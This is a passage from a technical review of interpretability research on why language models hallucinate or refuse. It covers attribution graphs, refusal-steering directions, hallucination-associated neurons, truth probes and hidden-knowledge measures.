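Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced the model's MLP layers with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They then calculated an "attribution graph" for a single prompt, which shows how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the output.

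One example is Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. The model completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in the chat format, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him.

In the graph for the apology, features related to sport make the model more likely to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect and leads it to apologise. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant feed directly into the "can't answer" group, so refusal seems to be the default in chat, before the model has processed anything specific about the question. Unknown-name features also make an apology more likely, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

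A question about Michael Jordan turns this default off. Features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "basketball". The Jordan features support that answer, and so does a general push to name a sport, triggered by the word "sport" in the question. A similar push was outweighed in Batkin's case. A correct answer can therefore use the same pathway as a guess, with specific information added.

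Lindsey and colleagues then boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt. Instead of apologising, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. The intervention removed the obstacle to answering without adding any information about Batkin, true or false. This is the most direct evidence that a model can decide to answer a question without having the answer. Inhibiting the same features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" in place of "basketball".

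### Recognising the name but lacking the fact

The circuit can also misfire without any intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model responded that it could not confidently name one.

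Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though less so than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed these "known" features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. When they boosted the same features in the question about Batson, the model invented a paper for him too, and stronger boosts had stronger effects.

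The model probably recognised Karpathy's name but lacked the particular fact. Familiarity with a person is a reasonable clue that one can answer a question about them, but doesn't guarantee it. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or just a plausible guess based on who the question is about.

Once the refusal was suppressed, the model named a well-known deep learning paper, a sensible guess for a deep learning researcher. That guess probably used stored associations with Karpathy, which would make it an associated hallucination, though nobody tested this by blocking the model's attention to his name. The pickleball answer looks unassociated. A gate that responds to familiarity should stop many unassociated hallucinations and let associated ones through, which is roughly what happened when Cheang and colleagues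 trained Llama to refuse.

A model can also fail to refuse when its hidden states clearly show that a name is made up. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates invented places and other entities from real ones. For invented ones, the direction lowered the scores of words that begin a refusal, pushing the output towards fabrication. The part of the hidden state outside this direction was typically about 12 times as large as the part along it. For a question about the capital of "Norlandia", the logit lens gave about 99 percent probability to the fragment "Nor", the start of the invented name.

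### How far to trust the attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present. The graphs describe a substitute model that only approximates the real one. They also take the real model's attention patterns as given, so they can't show why a head attended to one word and not another. This gap is serious here because Ferrando and colleagues found that familiarity with a name works partly through attention.

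The interventions are better evidence because the researchers carried them out on the real model. The method holds activations in the earlier layers at their altered values, which guarantees some agreement with the graphs but can't account for changes in the model's actual answers. Most of these changes fitted the proposed circuit, but boosting the unknown-name features failed to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the circuit is only part of the explanation.

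The method is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that each circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Partly for this reason, the explanation of natural misfires is based on the Karpathy example, which shows that a hallucination can arise this way in one model, but not how often this happens.

### A model that answers by default

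Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports the opposite default in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open chat model. Kazei used Google's Gemini to generate 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some were about well-known facts, some were about obscure facts probably in the training data, and most of the rest were about events after the training data ended.

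| Type of question | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure facts | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the training cutoff | 95 | 147 | 246 |

The model never refused questions about obscure facts, even though it got two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it named Jean-Pierre Jeunet as the director of *Three Colors: Blue*, which Krzysztof Kieślowski directed. It refused only questions about recent events. Nearly all of those questions mention a year, and its refusals typically began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Whether the model refuses therefore seems to depend more on the date in the question than on whether it has the answer.

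The date can't be the whole explanation, since the model also gave 246 wrong answers to recent questions. Kazei trained a probe on the hidden state just before the first word of the response. Among recent questions, the probe distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers with 87.0 percent accuracy, compared with 77.4 percent for the best classifier without access to the hidden state. So the model has usually settled on refusing or answering before it starts writing, for reasons that can't be fully inferred from the question's wording.

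Models differ in their default tendency to refuse. Of the questions about recent events that each model failed to answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5 percent and Qwen about 37 percent, and Gemma 2 2B fell in between. On PopQA, a separate set of factual questions, Llama refused 62.9 percent and Qwen 1.7 percent. Kazei suggests that training after the base model stage sets the default. Llama 3's developers taught it to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found nothing comparable in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. However, Ferrando and colleagues quote a passage in Gemma 2's technical report about training data that encourages refusals, so the contrast with Gemma is less clear.

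Kazei cites Ferrando and colleagues when grouping Gemma 2 with Claude 3.5 Haiku as models that abstain by default, but their results don't really establish this. Gemma's refusals fell sharply without the unknown-entity feature, which suggests that it needs an active signal to refuse. Only the Haiku study traced a refusal back to the chat format itself. Kazei's evidence about Qwen comes from its behaviour and late-layer hidden states, and no one has traced the circuit that leads to them. The Haiku and Qwen studies reach different conclusions about which response is the default, but both find that a model's readiness to answer can change while its knowledge stays the same.

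### Forcing a refusal

Kazei next found the direction in the hidden states that separates refusals from wrong answers, and added it to the hidden state once, at the last token of the prompt, to push the model away from or towards refusal. The added vector was 1.2 times the typical length of the hidden state when pushing away from refusal and 0.9 times when pushing towards it. The table gives the results for 30 questions of each type.

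| Original response | What Kazei measured | Pushed away from refusal | No push | Pushed towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opens with refusal words | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong answer | Becomes a refusal | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Remains a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Becomes a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Remains correct | 93% | 100% | 57% |

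The push almost always changed the opening words, but only 30 percent of the wrong answers became refusals. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the model originally answered Luis Llosa instead of Jacques Audiard. After the push, its answer began with "As of 2024" but still named the wrong director, Miguel Ángel Martínez.

Kazei got much the same result without changing the hidden states. Forcing the first word to be "As" turned 11 of the 30 wrong answers (37 percent) into refusals, and forcing "No" did the same for 27 percent. With so few questions, the true rate for "As" could be from about 20 to 56 percent. Still, the similar results suggest that the direction mainly selects the first word, and the model then continues as it would after any text that starts that way.

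All 30 natural refusals remained refusals without a push, but most responses forced to open with a refusal went on to answer. A natural refusal therefore involves something beyond its first word that a single push doesn't supply.

Pushing refusals towards answering mostly produced false answers, so the refusals had not been hiding knowledge. When correct answers were pushed towards refusal, more than half still contained the fact. In Kazei's account, the direction controls how the response opens, and what follows depends on whether the fact is present.

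The results depend on the model and the strength of the push. In Gemma 2 2B, pushes no longer than the hidden state turned 30 to 40 percent of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20 percent for pushes in random directions. A much stronger push raised this to 87 percent. Llama gave too few wrong answers for a proper test. Qwen graded all the responses, including its own. Another model regraded 60 of the steered responses and agreed with Qwen on 85 percent of them.

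### A search for the mark of a confabulation

If answering is Qwen's default, a false answer may need no special trigger. Kazei searched for one using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at the model's last layer. One feature was active in every refusal, and adding it made the model open with refusal words on all 30 questions tested. The same feature was also active, usually more weakly, in 49 percent of the wrong answers.

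No comparable features turned up for the wrong answers. The features most associated with them reflected the topic, the phrasing of the question or the format of an attempted answer. Kazei concludes that a confabulation is the model's ordinary attempt to answer, made without the fact. This resembles M.G.F. Martin's purely negative account of hallucination in people.

The search covered one dictionary at one layer. Other researchers had trained that dictionary on the base model, and it captured only about half the variation in the chat model's hidden states. Kazei also looked only just before the first word, but a mark of falsehood might appear later, as the model writes the answer. Two other groups did report positive marks of this kind.

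### Neurons that are more active in wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, examined individual neurons, which are the values between an MLP layer's two matrices. They asked six models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, each question from the trivia set TriviaQA ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without abstaining.

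For each neuron, at the words that state the answer, they measured

contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds ÷ length of the layer's whole output.

The researchers trained a classifier to use these contributions to recognise wrong answers, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are called hallucination-associated neurons, or H-neurons. They made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

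On new TriviaQA questions, the classifiers were right 70 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 percent for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. Their accuracy was 66 to 76 percent on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as a nonexistent medicine, it ranged from 72 to 97 percent in five models but was only 43 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing.

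Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, to follow a misleading text, to abandon a right answer when the user objected, and to comply with harmful requests. The increases weren't always smooth, and smaller models tended to change more. Gao and colleagues call this over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety, which would make inventing an answer one way of complying.

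The H-neurons seem to form during pretraining. Classifiers trained on the chat models also performed above chance on the corresponding base models, and later training changed these neurons' weights less than most other neurons' weights. Gao and colleagues connect this to Kalai and colleagues' argument that fitting a model to text already produces errors. A pretraining origin is also consistent with the finding that Gemma's familiarity features exist before chat training.

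### Which neurons?

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, using stricter labels and three sets of questions. Detection held up, with an AUROC in Gemma of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on the biomedical questions and 0.628 on NQ-Open, a set of questions from web searches. The classifiers used between 4 and 9 of the 348,160 neurons.

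The particular neurons labeled H-neurons are less important than the name suggests. Of 22 H-neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons the classifier had not selected. A classifier limited to a short list will pick one neuron from a correlated group more or less arbitrarily. Retraining on resampled data changed many of the selections. The lists for the biomedical and web questions had no neurons in common, so no neuron appeared on the lists for all three sets of questions.

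Even so, a classifier trained on one set always did better than chance on the others. The one trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on biomedical questions. The models therefore contain a signal that carries over between subjects. But the signal is spread over many neurons, and the H-neurons are a sample of them.

Cavus and colleagues also conclude that the neurons have a real effect as a group. When they set Gemma's H-neurons to zero, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. But it also fell, to 48.2 percent, when they silenced random neurons in the same layers, so more than half of the drop could come from silencing any neurons there. The drop was statistically significant, but the test compared silencing the H-neurons with no intervention, not with silencing random neurons. They didn't check whether the model got worse at other tasks, and say that this should be the next step.

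If the H-neurons put false content into answers, silencing them should make answers more accurate, but accuracy fell slightly. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, so the fall could mean that the model refused more often or that it became slightly worse at everything.

### Features for particular kinds of error

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, make the more specific claim that certain features drive certain types of error. They used a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on Gemma-2-9B. They first measured how far hidden states lay from the average for true answers. The gap between false and true answers was close to zero through the first half of the network, then grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35. They liken this to a phase transition, such as water freezing, and concentrate on those layers.

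Within them, they scored every feature by how much it favours the wrong answer over the right one:

score = activation × [feature vector · (vector for the wrong token − vector for the right token)].

The token vectors come from the model's final matrix. A positive score means the feature raises the wrong token's logit relative to the right one's. A classifier using the 100 highest-scoring features had an AUROC of 0.93 on questions like those it was trained on and 0.80 on TriviaQA.

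Chen and colleagues describe four features in detail. The first is associated with answers that wrongly give the year 1993, and the second with numbers that are slightly off, such as a date four years too late. The third is associated with confusion between people in the same field, such as Tesla and Edison, and the fourth with swaps between other celebrities, such as Tolkien and Rowling. For three of the features, the ten examples with the highest activation were all hallucinations. For the other feature, nine of the ten were.

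These figures overstate how closely the features are tied to error. Chen and colleagues chose these four features because the examples that activated them most were hallucinations, so the high shares largely reflect that selection. Calculating the score also requires the right answer. A feature that raises the logit of "1993" will contribute to a correct answer when the true year is 1993 and to an error when it is 1989. Like the association between Obama and Chicago, the feature favours particular content, and whether that content is true depends on the question.

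The score also includes only each feature's calculated direct effect on the output and leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature. Chen and colleagues propose intervening on these features as a promising next step. We can't say that a feature drives its type of error until someone shows that removing the feature prevents that error and leaves correct answers intact.

### False content or readiness to answer

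The H-neurons are the better candidate for a general mark of hallucination, and the over-compliance results suggest that they reflect readiness to answer. However, Gao and colleagues selected the neurons by comparing right answers with wrong ones, and the model had answered in both cases. If it was ready to answer both times, readiness shouldn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

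A classifier can partly separate wrong answers from right ones by measuring only the model's push to respond, because the model doesn't answer every question. Suppose a model answers whenever it has the fact or has a strong push to respond, and the strong push occurs on half of all questions, whether or not the model has the fact. Every wrong answer then comes with a strong push, since the model would otherwise have abstained, but only half of the right answers do. The classifier would therefore label all of the wrong answers and half of the right ones correctly. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it would be 75 percent accurate, about as accurate as the H-neurons are on TriviaQA.

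The questions about invented things support the same conclusion. No answer about a nonexistent medicine can be true, so the truthful responses in that test were presumably refusals or corrections. Most of the classifiers' best results came from this test, which contrasts answering with declining.

The explanation just given would hardly apply to base models, which have had no training in when to abstain, yet the classifiers still worked on them. The neurons may also respond to weak recall, or to hard questions in general, because questions that a model always gets wrong are harder than those it always gets right. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in another Gemma chat model that seems to do something similar. It was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732, and in ordinary text it responds to statements that something is undisclosed or still under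 investigation. A feature like that represents something like uncertainty, which a model can have even when its answer is right.

Correct guesses would help to settle the matter. When a model guesses a birthplace correctly, it has the same readiness to answer and weak recall as when it guesses wrong, and only the truth of the answer differs. If the H-neurons are equally active in both cases, they mark guessing. Gao and colleagues can't tell, because they kept only questions that a model got right ten times out of ten or wrong ten times out of ten, which removed nearly all the lucky guesses.

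## Truth directions and what they measure

Gao and colleagues looked for neurons that are more active when an answer is wrong. Other researchers have asked more broadly whether a model's hidden states differ between true and false statements, and several groups have reported truth directions that separate the two. If one of these directions also separated a model's own true and false answers, hallucination and correct recall would differ inside the model even if the same steps produced both. Whether a direction does this depends on what it measures and on the statements used to find it.

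### Finding a direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used one of the simplest methods. They ran Meta's LLaMA-2 models on true and false statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and saved one hidden state for each. They then averaged the hidden states of the true statements, did the same for the false ones, and subtracted:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones. To classify a new statement with hidden state *x*, the probe uses the numbers in θ as its weights, which gives the score θ · *x*.

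Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. Two true statements give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2). Two false statements give (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average to (1, 3). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives θ = (3, −1). A new statement at (4, 1) scores 3 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 11, and one at (1, 1) scores 2. The threshold is 5, the score of the point halfway between the averages, so the probe labels (4, 1) true and (1, 1) false. The arithmetic is the same for real hidden states, which have thousands of numbers.

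Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide which hidden state to save. They asked a model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, copied in activations from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago", and checked whether the model moved towards "TRUE". Patching had an effect at the city name, at the statement's last word and full stop, and at the very end of the prompt. Information about the whole statement seems to collect at its end, so they saved the hidden state at the full stop.

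A more common method, logistic regression, finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples. If the examples also vary in some way unrelated to truth, it tilts the weights to cancel that variation, whereas subtracting averages does not. The tilted weights may classify well but point away from the direction the model uses.

### The first probes and the problem of "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to label statements as true or false from a model's hidden states. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one topic. It did fairly well on the sixth topic.

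Collin Burns and colleagues did without labels. They paired each statement with its opposite and trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that minimise

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small when the probabilities of a statement and its opposite sum to one, as they should. The second is small when the probe clearly favors one of the two. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80 percent, slightly better than the models' own answers when asked whether a statement was true. But accuracy was only 62.1 percent on GPT-J, the only model in their study built like today's chatbots.

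Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both methods on LLaMA 30B and found that both failed on negated statements. Probes like Azaria and Mitchell's, trained on other topics, classified 81 to 83 percent of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60 percent.

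A score well below chance suggests that the probes were detecting something that negation doesn't change. "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" is false, but it still links the earth with orbiting the sun. A probe that measures how well the parts of a sentence go together would label it true.

The unsupervised method failed more completely. In one layer, the probe gave ordinary sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. These values almost perfectly minimise the formula above, but the probe had only learned to detect negation, and its accuracy was 55 percent.

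Marks and Tegmark designed their study partly in response. They used short, unambiguous statements about facts their models had very likely learned, and trained some probes on statements together with their negations. In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions for statements about cities and for their negations were roughly perpendicular in one middle layer but aligned in later ones. The directions were also better aligned in larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95 percent of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Numbers and Spanish words have little in common on the surface, so this is good evidence that the probes detected something general.

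They also checked that the probes weren't simply measuring how probable the text was. Probability and truth often conflict in negated statements. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements.

Finally, they shifted the hidden states along the direction and asked the model whether a statement was true. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. With a direction found from statements about cities and their negations, the effect in the 13-billion-parameter model was 0.85 on Spanish vocabulary, and 0.97 for the reverse shift. Directions from logistic regression had much weaker effects, 0.33 and 0.52, even though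 the two kinds of probe classified about equally well.

Marks and Tegmark concluded that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements along a direction. But shifting hidden states along the direction for probable text, which was a poor guide to truth, also changed verdicts on statements, with effects of 0.70 and 0.54. They could not fully explain this. So a direction doesn't necessarily represent truth just because shifting along it changes a model's verdict.

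### Truth, common belief or familiarity

Levinstein and Herrmann also raised an objection that better training data can't easily remove. Researchers train probes on statements they can label with confidence, and nearly all such statements are also commonly believed, easy to verify and acceptable to the scientific community. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests. Training without labels doesn't solve the problem, because the method of Burns and colleagues only requires that the probabilities assigned to a statement and its denial sum to one. "This is true and commonly believed" and its denial meet that condition just as well as "this is true" and its denial.

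Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to a forecaster who predicts share prices accurately by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle doesn't believe the forecasts or act on them. Likewise, a probe's accurate outputs may not reflect what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses them in its task, and they could misrepresent the property. A later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief, and acknowledges that language models may have no representations that meet them.

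Marks and Tegmark's interventions partly meet the condition about use, at least when a model is asked to judge a statement. They acknowledge that their simple statements don't let them distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

A direction cannot measure truth itself, because a statement such as "Maria Lopes is mayor" can become false without any change in the hidden states it produces. A direction can at most measure something that usually accompanies truth. The obvious candidate is agreement with what the model stored in training, and a measure of that agreement could account for negation and apply across topics.

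Truth directions may instead measure familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) fits probes to statements, applies them to transformed versions of the same statements, and relates the results to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. It concludes that truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance. If so, a probe could classify a true statement as false because its wording is unusual. The transfer from numbers to Spanish vocabulary counts against a purely superficial account, at least for the larger LLaMA-2 models.

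### Statements a model reads and answers it writes

These probes all classify statements that researchers gave the model. Detecting hallucinations is a different task because it requires classifying answers that the model has just produced. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude question answering, such as "What country is Paris in? France", from the kind of truth they study.

Suppose a truth direction measures only whether a statement agrees with the model's stored associations. If a researcher gives the model "Paris is in Vietnam", the statement conflicts with those associations, and a probe that uses the direction correctly marks it as false. Such a probe will be right nearly every time on statements about well-known facts. But suppose the model itself states that Obama was born in Chicago. It wrote "Chicago" because its stored associations favoured that answer, so the answer agrees with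 them about as well as a true one would, and the probe could be almost useless for detecting this kind of error. It could still catch answers that the model produced when it had few relevant associations, since there would be little for those answers to agree with.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer questions in their own words, and trained linear probes at different positions in the text. The signal was strongest at what they call the exact answer tokens, the words that would change whether the answer is correct if they were changed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC on TriviaQA for the chat versions.

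| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best output-based score, at the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the last word written | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The hidden states at the answer therefore carry a useful signal, but most of it is present before the model writes anything. The probe at the end of the question achieves about three-quarters of the final improvement over guessing in Mistral, and about four-fifths in Llama. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. It could simply measure how difficult the question is, or how much the model has retrieved about the subject. The further rise at the answer, from 0.76 to 0.85 in Mistral, more plausibly reflects the particular words the model produced.

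Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine of their ten sets of questions, which covered factual recall, arithmetic, common sense and film reviews. Most probes did better than chance, but their advantage largely disappeared when the researchers subtracted the score of their best detector based on the model's output. This happened even though the scoring also credited probes whose signals were consistently reversed. The advantage remained between sets that call on similar skills, such as TriviaQA and questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness instead of a universal one. That fits much better with a signal that comes from whatever process produced the answer, such as factual recall, than with a single truth direction. The same hidden states can also be used to predict how a model errs, with much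 better results when its guesses are scattered than when it repeats an error.

### How much comes from the question

A probe that reads a hidden state before the answer may be learning to recognize hard questions. Kazei tested this by training four other classifiers on the question alone. One used the individual words and another used features such as length. The other two added the subject area and a label for the question's intended difficulty. Kazei counted the hidden state as adding information only if the probe beat the best of these classifiers.

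On Kazei's own questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states predicted whether an answer would be correct 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best question-based classifier. The probe did 3.0 points better on questions about facts from before the training cutoff and 2.5 points worse on obscure facts alone. All of these differences are within the noise. Without the comparison to question-based classifiers, the probe might have seemed to reveal what the model knew.

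The results for other models and questions were quite different. Kazei used equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from two public sets.

| Model | Points added on PopQA | Points added on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Model size doesn't explain the gap, since the larger Qwen model barely improved on the smaller one. Llama's frequent refusals, which count as incorrect answers here, explain little of it, since its hidden states still added 20.8 and 17.7 points when refusals were excluded. Kazei suspects the gap comes from the stage of Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it had been getting wrong, but no one has tested this by changing only the training.

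Llama's signal also carried over between sets of questions. When Kazei trained a probe on one of the three sets and applied it to the others without refitting, the probe kept, on average, 81 percent of its advantage over always choosing the more common label. Qwen's and Gemma 2 2B's probes lost all of theirs. Llama's result doesn't contradict Orgad and colleagues, because all three sets test factual recall. The baseline is also weaker than the one in the table because it ignores the question, so some of what transferred could be a general signal of question difficulty.

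These numbers show that something in Llama distinguishes questions it will get right from those it will get wrong, beyond what the wording gives away, but not that Llama represents whether its answer is true. Its hidden state could contain a measure of how much the model knows about the subject, which would be a by-product of recall that a classifier that only counts words could not detect. Kazei makes a related point about why refusals were easier to predict than correctness in Qwen. The model produces the refusal, so its activations must encode it at some stage. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model need not represent correctness at all.

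Kazei's probes stop before the first word of the answer, so they can't measure what the hidden states add once the answer exists. To measure that, Li and colleagues combined five kinds of information in one detector: what the answer was, its length and format, its text, the model's scores and consistency over repeated samples, and the prompt. They then added hidden states taken at the answer. In one task, the model had to give catalogue numbers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and a response was wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. The other task used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The table gives the AUROC, and the detector in every row includes the full text of the response.

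| Model and task | Without hidden states | Hidden states alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

On catalogue numbers, the AUROC of 0.944 from hidden states alone is weaker evidence of an internal mark of falsehood than it appears. The other detector already had nearly all of the same information, and adding hidden states raised its score by only 0.002. This task leaves little room for improvement because the number itself often reveals the error. For Qwen, a classifier that saw only the numbers scored 0.983. The same numbers could appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier could learn which ones were invented.

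The multiple-choice results are more informative. Hidden states alone did slightly better than all the other information combined, and adding them to that information improved detection modestly in both models, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. The hidden states therefore contain information about these errors that this detector could not find in the output. However, the questions all concern one field, and the gain depends on the classifier used to read the hidden states. In Qwen, there was almost no gain when the classifier was a small neural network.

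### The answer the model keeps

A correctness probe may measure how firmly a model has settled on an answer. Models have usually settled firmly on their right answers, so firmness and correctness would be hard to tell apart in a single exchange. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated them by continuing the conversation. Tran trained a linear probe on a model's first answers to short factual questions, froze it, and applied it again after the user had repeated the question, agreed with the model, or supplied a right or wrong answer.

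In one set of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 81 were wrong and stayed wrong when the user asked again. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 different questions involved. The answers had become no truer, so the probe can't have been measuring truth alone. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it. Tran concludes that the score is associated with an answer's persistence.

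That conclusion seems a little too strong, because the score fell when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A truth signal would also do that, and it would rise when the model corrected an error. Only the score's rise when the model stayed wrong counts clearly against truth, and the probe may well respond partly to truth. In Qwen2.5-7B, the pattern held on questions the probe had not seen, and the score changed more than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Llama 3 8B gave the pattern some support after Tran trimmed that model's answers, but the pattern did not hold on new questions in four other models. Tran also didn't change any activations, so the evidence is only correlational.

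### Right answers that the model doesn't write

The best way to control for a question's difficulty is to compare several answers to it. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used their probe to choose among them. For Mistral on TriviaQA, this improved accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some types of error, including questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. Part of that gain comes from selecting questions where the model's usual answer is wrong, since sometimes choosing a different answer can only help. But the probe also improved accuracy overall, which this selection can't explain.

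Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this idea into a definition of knowledge. For a given question, they take every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect candidate answer, and calculate

*K* = number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ number of pairs.

*K* is much like an AUROC computed within one question. The score can be external, such as the model's probability of writing an answer or of replying "True" when asked if the answer is correct, or internal, from a probe on the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than any external one.

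One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" Volvo's B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking by probability placed the correct answer higher in three pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

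Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. On average, the probe's *K* was 40 percent higher than the best external score's. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. For 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, though the model had not written it in any of the 1,000 attempts.

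A probe can't produce these rankings from the question's difficulty, which is the same for every candidate. The rankings also don't simply reflect how settled an answer is, since the model would almost never give some of the top-ranked answers. This is the strongest evidence so far that right and wrong answers leave different traces inside a model. The probe might still be using the answer's form, since both correct candidates in the bus example repeat the word "Volvo" from the question.

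The ranking is also unreliable. The models answered 21.2 percent of questions correctly with greedy decoding and 23.7 percent when the probe selected among sampled answers. Selecting a correct sample whenever there was one would have given 44.3 percent. So when the samples included a correct answer, the probe selected a wrong one almost half the time.

Even the successful rankings don't require a separate process for errors. To score "Volvo Buses", the researchers added it to the model's input next to the question and read the resulting hidden state. The candidate can then trigger associations that the question alone did not. People similarly recognise names they couldn't have recalled, and Calderon and colleagues found that models did better on factual questions when they could choose from a list. On this view, the probe detects how well a candidate fits what the model stored, and the same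 recall process operates on right and wrong candidates.

Gemma's preference for "BMW" looks like an associated hallucination, because the model presumably learned that BMW makes a B58. The probe ranked "Volvo" only slightly higher, giving "Volvo" a 0.08 probability of being correct and "BMW Group" 0.065. "Volvo Buses" scored highest, at 0.465. A detector that accepted only answers above 0.5 would have rejected all six candidates, including the two correct ones. A user who asks the question sees only one answer, not the alternatives that the probe ranked.

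## Confidence signals and confident errors

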